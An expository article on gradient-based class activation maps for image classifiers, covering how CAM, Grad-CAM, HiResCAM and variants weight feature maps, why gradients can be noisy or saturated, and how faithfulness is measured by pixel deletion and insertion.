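# The reliability of gradient-based class activation maps: gradient noise, faithfulness and computing cost

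## How a class activation map is made

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image a classifier used to reach its answer. If the classifier labels a photograph "dog", the map for "dog" should be bright where there is evidence of a dog and dark elsewhere. Researchers use these maps to debug classifiers, to find biases in training data and, in medicine, to check whether a diagnosis rests on the diseased tissue. The technique dates from the mid-2010s. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that propose, refine or test such a method. Nearly all the methods add up grids of numbers from inside the classifier, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give each grid.

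### From image to class score

These classifiers are mostly convolutional neural networks. The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, with a brightness value for each colour at each pixel. Its first layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers. The network slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds the products. The sum is large where the patch of image matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The sums from all positions form a new grid, called the filter's feature map or channel, so a layer has as many channels as filters.

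The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps, and so on through the network. Later layers tend to respond to larger and more specific things, such as parts of objects, and their maps are usually smaller. In the chest X-ray networks trained for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), an image of 224×224 pixels ends up as feature maps of 7×7 cells. Each cell corresponds to a patch 32 pixels wide, although its value depends on a wider area of the image.

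The network uses the last feature maps to compute one number per class, called the class score or logit. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of these powers over all classes. CAM methods usually explain the score rather than the probability.

A forward pass computes class scores from an image, and a backward pass then works back from a score to compute gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to one cell of a feature map is the rate at which the score changes when that cell's value rises slightly. If raising the cell by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, the gradient there is 2. A negative gradient means that the score falls as the cell's value rises. The backward pass applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, so a single pass yields the gradient for every cell of every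 feature map. All the standard software for neural networks already includes this computation because training depends on it.

### The common formula

Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of some layer and $\alpha_k^c$ the channel weight, the number that sets how much this map counts for class $c$. The class activation map is then

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The sum works cell by cell, so the top-left cell of the result is the weighted sum of all the top-left cells. ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with zero. This keeps the regions that count as evidence for the class and removes those that count against it, which often belong to another object in the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and counted an error when the class was wrong or the box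 missed the object. Without ReLU, the error rate rose from about 60% to 75%. Most of the methods that Eshghi and colleagues review still use a non-negative function such as ReLU.

Gradient-based methods usually use the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to the most class-specific patterns and its feature maps still have a spatial layout. When Selvaraju and colleagues moved to shallower layers, localisation got steadily worse.

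Two final steps turn the result into a picture. The first rescales the values to the range from 0 to 1. *CF-CAM* (He, Pan and Yao, 2025), for example, applies ReLU and then divides every cell by the largest value. The second step enlarges the small grid to the size of the image, commonly by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the nearest cells.

Enlarging the map makes it smooth without adding detail. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that the coarse 14×14 grid was why their maps failed to pick out bicycles, which have very thin frames. Rescaling discards the overall strength of the evidence, because the brightest cell always gets the value 1, whether the class score is high or low. Two equally vivid maps may therefore represent very different amounts of support.

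### Where the weights come from

The original method, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, presented at a conference in 2016, reads the weights directly from the network. It requires a particular design, the CAM architecture. In this design the network averages each of the last feature maps over space, which leaves one number per channel, and a single linear layer multiplies these averages by learned weights $w_k^c$ and adds them up. With $Z$ cells in each feature map, the class score is (leaving aside a constant term)

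$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}.$$

The second form only swaps the order of the two sums, which makes the inner sum a value for one location $(i,j)$. The class score is the average of these values over the image. So $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c$, and before ReLU the map splits the score exactly into contributions from the cells of the grid. Zhou and colleagues did not use ReLU, which later methods added.

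Zhou and colleagues' maps located objects surprisingly well for networks trained only on class labels. On a standard localisation test, their best network had an error of 37.1%, against 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network whose training had included boxes around the objects. The drawback was that many networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, and they had to remove these layers and retrain the networks. This raised the classification error of VGGnet, a popular network, from 31.2% to 33.4%.

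Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, removes the need for a special design. It takes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to each cell of a feature map and averages over the map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The network can have any layers between the feature maps and the score, as long as gradients can pass through them. Selvaraju and colleagues applied the method to networks that classify images, write captions and answer questions about pictures, without retraining them.

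CAM and Grad-CAM agree in a CAM architecture. Each cell of map $k$ adds $w_k^c/Z$ times its value to the score, so the gradient in every cell, and therefore the average gradient, is $w_k^c/Z$. The factor $1/Z$ is the same for all channels and disappears when the map is rescaled. In other networks the gradient can differ from cell to cell and from image to image, so the Grad-CAM weight is a local approximation to what the later layers do. Selvaraju and colleagues call this weight a "partial linearization" of the network.

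### A worked example

Suppose the last layer of a CAM architecture has two channels of 2×2 cells, and the weights for the class "dog" are 2 and 1. The table shows the calculation, first with these weights and then with the first weight changed to −2.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Sum with weights 2 and 1 | Finished map | Sum with weights −2 and 1 | Finished map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 | −6 | 0 |
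| Top right | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

With the weights 2 and 1, the brightest cell is at the top left. Each feature map averages 1, so the class score is 2×1 + 1×1 = 3, which is also the average of the four sums. Grad-CAM's weights are 2/4 and 1/4, so its four sums are 1.5, 0.75, 0 and 0.75. Dividing these by the largest, 1.5, gives the same finished map.

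Flipping the sign of one weight moves the bright spot to the opposite corner, although the image and the feature maps are unchanged. In the CAM architecture, this would make a different network, whose score for "dog" is −1. Rescaling hides the negative score, because the finished map still contains a cell with the value 1. A wrong sign is more troubling when the weight is only a method's estimate, because the explanation then changes while the network's score is still 3.

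Selvaraju and colleagues deliberately negated all the gradients to make "counterfactual" maps, which mark the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the counterfactual map for "cat" should mark the dog. In the example above, negating both weights leaves no values above zero, so the map is blank and no cell counts as evidence against the class.

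It is less clear how much negative weights help in practice. Bae, Noh and Kim (2020), as summarised by Eshghi and colleagues, found that negative weights can suppress parts of the true object, and proposed setting them to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues had seen something similar when they discarded the signs by taking the absolute value of every gradient, which reduced localisation error by about 1.5 percentage points. They put little trust in the gain because the maps looked somewhat worse to them and because most of the test images contained objects of only one class, where confusing evidence for a class with evidence against it has little effect on the error.

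### Faithfulness, robustness and plausibility

A bright spot in the right place is therefore weak evidence that a map is a good explanation, and "good" has several meanings in the literature. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. A heatmap is faithful to the degree that it marks the regions the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree because any explanation simpler than the model loses some information and will be wrong about some inputs.

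A faithful map is often most useful when it looks wrong, because it can reveal that the network relies on the wrong features. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the network had learned to use gender as a shortcut. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on the balanced set rose to 90%. This improvement is indirect evidence that the maps showed what the network relied on, and it is better evidence than the maps' appearance alone.

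Robustness is the degree to which a map stays the same under disturbances that leave the model's decision unchanged, such as a little noise in the image. Jacovi and Goldberg note a common assumption in the field that a model making similar decisions on similar inputs does so for similar reasons. On that assumption, a map that changes greatly between near-identical images cannot be faithful to all of them. However, a robust map can still be uninformative. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the explanation least sensitive to disturbances is a constant one, such as the same uniform grey map for every image, which would reveal nothing about the model.

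Plausibility is the most misleading of these properties, because it is what people judge when they look at a heatmap. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify which hospital system had produced a chest X-ray, with more than 99.9% accuracy for two of the three systems. Their activation maps showed that the laterality labels, which mark left and right on the film, could be particularly influential. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from one hospital than in those from the others, so the hospital alone was a good predictor of the disease. If a pneumonia classifier relied on such a label but its heatmap highlighted the infected part of the lung, a radiologist would find the map convincing even though it hid the actual basis of the prediction.

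Asking more experts whether a map is faithful would not help. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to scoring a map by its overlap with a lesion outlined by a doctor, because the outline marks where the model should have found its evidence. A map can overlap the object and still be unfaithful if the model relied on the background, as Eshghi and colleagues note.

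### The price of a weight

A single forward pass produces everything in the common formula except the weights, so a map's computing time depends largely on how its weights are calculated. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, from the score to the chosen layer. Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, observes that earlier researchers ignored running time because the original CAM and the gradient methods were fast enough.

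A gradient measures only the effect of a very small change. It can fluctuate for reasons unrelated to what the model relies on (gradient noise), and it can be close to zero for an important feature (saturation). Gradient-free methods avoid these problems by changing the feature maps or the image and running the network again. Ablation-CAM removes one feature map at a time and records how far the class score falls. Score-CAM (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses each feature map as a mask over the image and takes that map's weight from the network's score for the masked image.

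Computing these weights takes a lot of computation because each channel needs its own forward pass. Eshghi and colleagues report that Score-CAM takes thousands of passes for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. According to He and colleagues, Ablation-CAM needs one more pass than there are channels. The networks of Zhou and colleagues had 1,024 channels in their last convolutional layer, so Ablation-CAM would need 1,025 passes to explain one image.

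## Why gradients can mislead, and when they are not noisy

The extra forward passes of a gradient-free method are justified only where gradients are a poor guide to what the network relies on. Gradients can be noisy or saturated, and Grad-CAM's averaging over positions can discard information that the gradient contained. A network can have any one of these problems without the others, and fixing one may not fix the others. In many popular networks, the gradient that Grad-CAM uses cannot be noisy.

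### Why a gradient can jump

Most convolutional networks also apply ReLU after their layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and is active if this sum is positive. As long as the same units stay active, the class score is a linear function of the image, so its gradient is constant. When a change in the image switches a unit on or off, the score follows a different linear function and the gradient jumps to a new value. The score itself remains continuous because the linear pieces meet where the unit switches.

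A network with a single input $x$ shows how misleading this can be:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.01) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.02).$$

The gradient is 1 for $x$ between 0 and 0.01, −2 between 0.01 and 0.02, and 2 above 0.02. As $x$ goes from 0 to 0.03, the score stays between −0.01 and 0.01. Yet going by the gradient, $x$ would be evidence for the class at 0.005, against it at 0.015 and for it again at 0.025.

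Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied such jumps in networks simple enough to plot. Each network took one number as input and gave one as output, and had 200 ReLU units in every hidden layer, with random, untrained weights. The researchers computed the gradient of the output with respect to the input at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient looked like a random walk, in which each value is close to its neighbours. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one point barely predicted the gradient at the next, only 0.016 away.

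They also proved how quickly the gradients become less similar with depth. In a plain network, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers between the unit and the output, so ten layers reduce it to about 0.001. A gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and each path whose units are all active contributes the product of its weights. If half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both, then a fraction $1/2^L$ of the paths is active for each input and $1/4^L$ for both. The two gradients therefore share only $1/2^L$ of their terms. The other terms have independent random weights and add no correlation.

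Residual networks (resnets), such as ResNet-50, suffer much less. Their skip connections add a block's input to its output. Combined with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, these connections slow the decline to roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a 100-layer resnet, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 if the network multiplies each block's contribution by 0.1, and 0.1 if it does not. Balduzzi and colleagues also compared convolutional networks on 256 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The pattern of similarity between the images' gradients quickly disappeared with depth in plain networks but was still visible in a 50-layer resnet.

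The formula $1/2^L$ does not apply directly to heatmaps. The analysis covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the shattering. The formula also assumes that two inputs share no more active units than they would by chance, while an image and a slightly noisy copy of it probably share many more.

In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues studied saliency maps, which show the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to an image, too little for a person to notice, and computed a trained network's gradient at small steps from the original to the noisy copy. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel changed substantially, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole image. The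 plot covers only one pixel of one image, but it shows that training does not always remove jumps in the gradient. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that these jumps make saliency maps noisy, and used this idea to develop a method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

### Rival explanations of noisy maps

Saliency maps usually have bright pixels scattered all over the picture, including plain background. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) complained that researchers had built many methods on explanations of this scatter that nobody had properly verified. They discussed three explanations. The jumps just described might produce meaningless local variation. Saturation might leave important pixels with small gradients, so that the map fails to highlight them. Or, as Smilkov and colleagues had already suggested, the maps might be right, because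 the network does depend on pixels scattered across the image. If so, the noise is informative and smoothing a map makes it less faithful.

Kim and colleagues tested the view that the noise is informative by training a network on CIFAR-10 images after replacing the upper left corner of every training image with the same 10×10 patch of random values. The patch could not help to tell the classes apart, and test accuracy did not change significantly, but the saliency maps still had non-zero values on the patch. Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can be misleading, but added that not all the noise has to come from irrelevant features.

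This experiment shows that a large gradient does not identify the pixels that carry information about the class. It leaves open whether the gradient correctly described what the score was sensitive to. Because the patch was identical in every training image, training gave the network no reason to become insensitive to changes in it. Altering the patch may well have changed the score, and a gradient measures only how the score responds to such changes.

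In another test with the same implication, they replaced the pixels with the largest gradients with a constant value, retrained the network on the altered images and measured its accuracy, repeating this for increasing shares of the pixels. Removing the most informative pixels first should make accuracy fall quickly. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.557 when pixels were ranked by gradient and 0.556 when they were ranked at random, so the pixels with the largest gradients were no more informative about the class than randomly chosen ones.

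Kim and colleagues attribute the noise to networks failing to filter out irrelevant features. A pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if every layer has at least one active unit that depends on it. If background features keep passing through ReLU, the background keeps its gradient. The researchers tested this on 100 images by setting either background or object activations to zero inside the network. Removing object activations reduced the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes much more than removing background activations did, yet the feature maps seemed to retain both kinds of feature about equally often. This last observation is the weakest part of the argument, because they made it by eye and left the counting to later work.

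They also traced the gradient backwards through Inception v4, a deep image classifier. In the late layers, the gradient was relatively small on irrelevant regions, but it grew there with each layer closer to the input. Class activation maps normally use the gradient at a late layer, before most of this growth occurs.

Several of these explanations may be true at once, but they call for different treatment. Only the jumps in the gradient are gradient noise in the strict sense, and averaging over nearby images can smooth them out. A steady gradient on the background remains after averaging because it is the same in all of those images.

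### Saturation

If a network's score is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the score rises with $x$ until both reach 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 3$, the score is 1 and the gradient is 0, so a gradient-based method would give $x$ no weight, even though setting $x$ to zero would reduce the score to 0. If $x$ were the average of a feature map, Grad-CAM would leave that map out of the explanation.

The gradient is exactly zero at $x=3$, and also at 2.9 and 3.1, so the problem is not noise, and averaging over slightly different inputs gives zero again. Revealing the effect takes a large change, such as removing the feature altogether. Averaging the gradient over the whole way from 0 to 3 also works. The slope is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3, and multiplying by the distance of 3 recovers the full contribution of 1. Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021)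 apply this idea to feature maps in *Integrated Grad-CAM*, arguing that Grad-CAM's averaged gradients underestimate how much the maps contribute.

Removing features one at a time does not always solve the problem. Suppose the score is the smaller of $x_1+x_2$ and 1, and both inputs equal 1. Both gradients are zero. Removing either input leaves the score at 1, so this method also gives both inputs a weight of zero. Averaging the gradients along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input a weight of 0.5.

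Softmax also saturates. With two classes, if the winning class's score leads by 5 points, its probability is 0.993, and increasing the lead by 0.1 points raises that probability by only about 0.0006. For this reason, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), which generally favours explaining probabilities, suggests that Grad-CAM may work better with pre-softmax class scores.

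### What averaging over space hides

The remaining fault can occur even when every gradient is exact and stable. Suppose that the last layer has a single feature map $A$ of 2×2 cells, and that the final linear layer has a separate weight for each position:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W\odot A=\begin{pmatrix}6&-2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

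The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. The last grid shows what each position contributes to the class score, which is 6 − 2 = 4. The gradient in each cell is the weight there. Grad-CAM averages these gradients, (3 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and multiplies the whole feature map by the result:

$$0.5\,A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two upper cells are equally bright, although the one on the right lowered the score by 2. The final ReLU cannot correct this, because the averaging has already removed the minus sign.

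A cell with no influence can light up in the same way. If the weight −1 were 0, the average would be 0.75 and both upper cells would get the value 1.5. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) points out that Grad-CAM can therefore violate the dummy axiom, a principle from game theory that a participant who never affects the outcome gets no credit.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) deliberately produced this error in a trained network. They modified VGG16, a classifier that ends in three fully connected layers, so that its last feature maps had 14 rows. They then permanently set to zero all the weights from the bottom nine rows to the next layer. As a result, a strip at the bottom of the image, 54 pixels high and covering 24% of the area, could not affect the score, but Grad-CAM still highlighted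 parts of it. The modified network placed the correct class among its top five answers for 87% of the test images.

The cause is the use of one weight for an entire feature map. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that the gradient-free methods Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM also assign one weight to each map. Hundreds of additional forward passes may improve that weight, but a single weight cannot fit two positions that the network treats differently.

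Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, had already identified the fault and proposed a simple remedy, which is to leave out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k\Big).$$

In the example, this gives 6 and −2 in the upper row, and the final map has a 1 at the top left and zeros elsewhere. The calculation takes no more compute than Grad-CAM.

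Draelos and Carin proved that the map is exact if the network ends in one linear layer. Such a network has a weight $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ for every channel and position, and its class score is

$$y^c=b^c+\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij},$$

where $b^c$ is a constant. The gradient with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^{c,k}_{ij}$. The value of the HiResCAM map at $(i,j)$, before ReLU, is therefore the inner sum, which is what that position adds to the score. Summed over all positions, the map gives the score minus the constant. Grad-CAM replaces all the weights of a channel by their average, so its cells generally do not correspond to any step in the network's calculation.

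The guarantee holds only at the last convolutional layer, and only when a single linear layer follows it. For networks with several fully connected layers, Draelos and Carin could compute HiResCAM maps but not prove that these highlight only relevant places. They knew of no gradient-based method with such a proof for arbitrary networks. The proof also applies to cells of the feature maps, so it cannot be used to tell which pixels behind a cell mattered.

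Draelos and Carin measured the size of the error on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlined objects from 20 classes. They removed the pooling step from two standard networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, because Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map in the original versions. In the altered ResNet, the average distance between Grad-CAM's maps and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, but this follows from the proof, so it is not independent evidence in HiResCAM's favour.

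Choosing between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM by how their maps look, or by how well they overlap with the object, can favor Grad-CAM even though it misreports the network's calculation. Draelos and Carin showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers, who for most classes judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM 80% of the time and HiResCAM 13%. In the same network, Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the outlined objects, at 31.8% against 29.1%.

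There is still a case for averaging if the gradient differs from cell to cell because of noise, and not because the positions matter differently. The average is then more reliable than any single value. With independent errors of equal size in the 49 cells of a 7×7 map, averaging makes the error seven times smaller. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) uses game theory to analyse the choice of whether to average. It treats the positions as players who jointly produce the score, and a player's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the players could join. For a linear approximation of the score, the Shapley values are exactly the HiResCAM map. Grad-CAM gives up this property but follows the feature maps more closely, and Cai considers those more dependable than the gradients. The strength of this defence depends on whether the gradients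 are noisy.

### Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM

Other gradient-based methods change the weight rule in other ways. Write $g^k_{ij}$ for the gradient of the class score with respect to one cell.

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted to stop small objects from fading. They imagined three feature maps of 80 cells, with 15, 4 and 2 active cells and a gradient of 1 in each active cell. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the map with the largest active area dominates the picture. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted sum of the positive gradients instead:

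$$\alpha_k=\sum_{i,j}\beta^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij}),\qquad \beta^k_{ij}=\frac{(g^k_{ij})^2}{2(g^k_{ij})^2+(g^k_{ij})^3\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}.$$

This omits the exponential of the class score, a factor shared by all channels. Where the gradient is positive, $\beta^k_{ij}$ simplifies to $1/(2+g^k_{ij}\sum A^k)$, which is positive because the network's own ReLU leaves no negative values in the feature maps. Where the gradient is negative, the ReLU in the formula sets the term to zero. Grad-CAM++ weights therefore cannot be negative, and a channel that lowers the class score can at most drop out of the map.

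The elaborate coefficients in Grad-CAM++ may not achieve much. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) reports several weak points in their derivation, including numerical instability, and finds that the method behaves very nearly like a version of Grad-CAM that averages only the positive gradients.

XGrad-CAM keeps the sign of each cell's gradient and weights the gradient by the activation there, so that $\alpha_k=\sum g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}\big/\sum A^k_{ij}$. LayerCAM (2021) works cell by cell, like HiResCAM, instead of using a single weight per channel. But it first sets negative gradients to zero, so it multiplies $A^k_{ij}$ by $\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})$. The table applies all these rules to the feature map with the position weights 3 and −1. It omits the lower row, which is always zero.

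| Method | Weight | Upper row before the final ReLU | Finished upper row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3/14 | 0.43, 0.43 | 1, 1 |
| XGrad-CAM | 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| LayerCAM | 3 and 0 | 6, 0 | 1, 0 |
| HiResCAM | 3 and −1 | 6, −2 | 1, 0 |

XGrad-CAM's cells add up to the correct score of 4, but it divides that score equally between a cell that raised it and one that lowered it. LayerCAM matches HiResCAM here only because the example has a single channel. If a second channel contributed −6 at the top left, the two contributions would cancel and HiResCAM would show 0 there, while LayerCAM would still show 6.

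### The constant gradient in a CAM architecture

The reason why CAM and Grad-CAM agree in a CAM architecture has a further consequence. A cell $A^k_{ij}$ appears in only one term of the class score, $w^c_kA^k_{ij}/Z$, and everything else is constant with respect to that cell. Hence

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{w^c_k}{Z}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on a classifier weight, which training has fixed, and the number of cells in the grid. If the weight is 0.98 and the grid has 7×7 cells, the gradient is 0.02 in every cell and for every image. Adding noise to the image changes the feature maps and the score but not the gradient, so averaging the gradient over a thousand noisy copies still gives 0.02. In this case, the gradient has no noise to remove unless someone deliberately adds noise to the gradient itself, as some experiments do.

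Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as examples of this architecture, so the result covers many of the networks that people explain in practice. It also rules out the other two faults at this layer. Averaging a channel's gradient over space loses nothing because its values are all equal, so CAM, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM all give the same finished map. The score cannot saturate with respect to the last feature maps because it depends on them linearly, so removing channel $k$ lowers the score by exactly $w^c_k$ times the channel's average.

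Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM do not reduce to CAM, because they discard negative weights. In the earlier example, the two feature maps had weights −2 and 1 for "dog", and only the bottom right cell raised the score. Both methods drop the first map and display the second, so the top right cell reaches a third of full brightness although it lowered the score by a quarter of a point. For a positive classifier weight $w$, the Grad-CAM++ weight is $w/(2+w\bar A)$, where $\bar A$ is the average of the feature map, so it varies from image to image even though the gradient is constant.

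Even with constant weights, the heatmap can still be unstable, because the feature maps depend on the image through all the earlier layers and a small disturbance may alter them considerably. If a Grad-CAM map from such a network changes noticeably when the image changes slightly, the instability comes from the feature maps, and smoothing the gradient cannot reduce it.

The derivation also applies only to the maps that enter the pooling step. If a program instead uses the last convolution's output before the ReLU, the gradient is $w^c_k/Z$ for active cells and zero for the others, and this pattern changes with the image.

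Much the same holds when the target is the probability in a two-class problem, such as "pneumonia" against "no pneumonia". Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the general derivative of softmax. For two classes with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ it becomes

$$\frac{\partial p_1}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=p_1p_2\,\frac{w^1_k-w^2_k}{Z}.$$

The factor $p_1p_2$ depends on the image (0.09 when $p_1$ is 0.9, 0.24 when $p_1$ is 0.6), but it multiplies every channel and cell equally, so it disappears when Grad-CAM divides the map by its largest value. Softmax saturation is therefore harmless here, as long as the computer does not round the factor to zero. The normalized map is the one for the difference between the two class scores, which may look different from the map for the first score alone.

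With more classes, the gradient of a probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{p_c}{Z}\sum_{j'\neq c}p_{j'}\,(w^c_k-w^{j'}_k).$$

Each term compares the class with one rival, and more likely rivals get more weight. The relative weights of the channels can now change from image to image, but only through the class probabilities, and they change gradually, without the jumps that occur when units switch.

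The gradient of a class score is not the only reasonable choice, even though it is free of noise. Adding the same number to all the class scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this by altering a network so that the added number depends strongly on one corner of the last feature maps. The predictions and the heatmaps for the probabilities stayed the same, but the heatmaps for the class scores became badly distorted. A version of the trick also works in a CAM architecture. Adding the same amount to channel $k$'s weight for every class changes the CAM map but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and the gradient is still constant.

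### Where noise can arise

Gradient noise occurs only if there are units between the chosen feature maps and the output that can switch on and off, such as the ReLUs between VGG16's fully connected layers. For networks of this kind, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the Grad-CAM weight of a feature map as a sum over all paths from the map to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights, but only if all the hidden units on it are active. A tiny change in the image can therefore change the Grad-CAM weight by adding or removing paths. If there is only one linear layer, the weight is constant because there are no hidden units.

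For example, let $a$ and $b$ be the averages of two feature maps and let the score be $a+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b-1)$. When $b$ is 0.99, the second map has a gradient of zero and is absent from the heatmap. When $b$ is 1.01, its weight is three times that of the first map, although the score has risen by only 0.03.

Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window of a feature map, is another source of switching. The gradient goes entirely to the cell with the largest value, and a little noise can change which cell that is. This switching affects HiResCAM, but it does not affect Grad-CAM if a single linear layer follows, because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the map and the average is the same whichever cell in the window receives it.

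Whether backpropagation makes Grad-CAM noisy depends on the network. In *Abs-CAM*, Zeng, Yan and colleagues (2022) claim that it does, and propose averaging the absolute values of the gradients instead. Noise from the fully connected layers could explain poor maps in VGG16 and VGG19, where they tested their method, but not at the last layer of ResNet-50.

Noise can return in ResNet-50 if the map comes from an earlier layer, which researchers sometimes use to get a finer grid. The gradient then passes back through the ReLUs of all the later layers, so it can vary with the image and from one position to the next, and averaging it over space again loses information. Skip connections should limit the shattering if Balduzzi and colleagues' results for untrained networks also hold for trained ones.

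Saliency maps are the most exposed to gradient noise because their gradient goes all the way back to the pixels. The fluctuating derivatives that Smilkov and colleagues reported and the random patch that Kim and colleagues used are evidence about gradients at the pixels, and do not show that the last-layer gradient is noisy. A researcher can easily check a given network and layer by computing the gradient of the same class score at that layer for two unrelated images. If the two gradients are identical, a denoising method has nothing to remove.

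## How faithfulness is measured, and how the measures fail

Faithfulness is harder to check than gradient noise because nobody has a correct map to compare with. Most tests use the map to choose how to alter the image, then record how the network's confidence changes. The results matter when choosing a method because different methods often produce different maps. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, applied many methods to the same ResNet-50 network and found an average correlation of only 0.48 between their maps.

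### Removing and restoring pixels

The deletion score measures how quickly the network's confidence in a class falls as the map's highest-ranked pixels are removed from the image. The insertion score measures how quickly that confidence rises as the same pixels are added to a blank image.

Let $I$ be the image, $I_0$ a reference image, such as a black or blurred one, and $M^{(k)}$ a mask with the value 1 at the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and 0 elsewhere. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the altered images after $k$ steps as

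$$I^{(k)}_{\mathrm{del}}=I\odot(1-M^{(k)})+I_0\odot M^{(k)},\qquad I^{(k)}_{\mathrm{ins}}=I\odot M^{(k)}+I_0\odot(1-M^{(k)}).$$

If $p_c$ is the network's probability for the class and $N$ the number of pixels, the scores are

$$\mathrm{Deletion}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_c\big(I^{(k)}_{\mathrm{del}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{Insertion}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_c\big(I^{(k)}_{\mathrm{ins}}\big).$$

These are the areas under the two confidence curves. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

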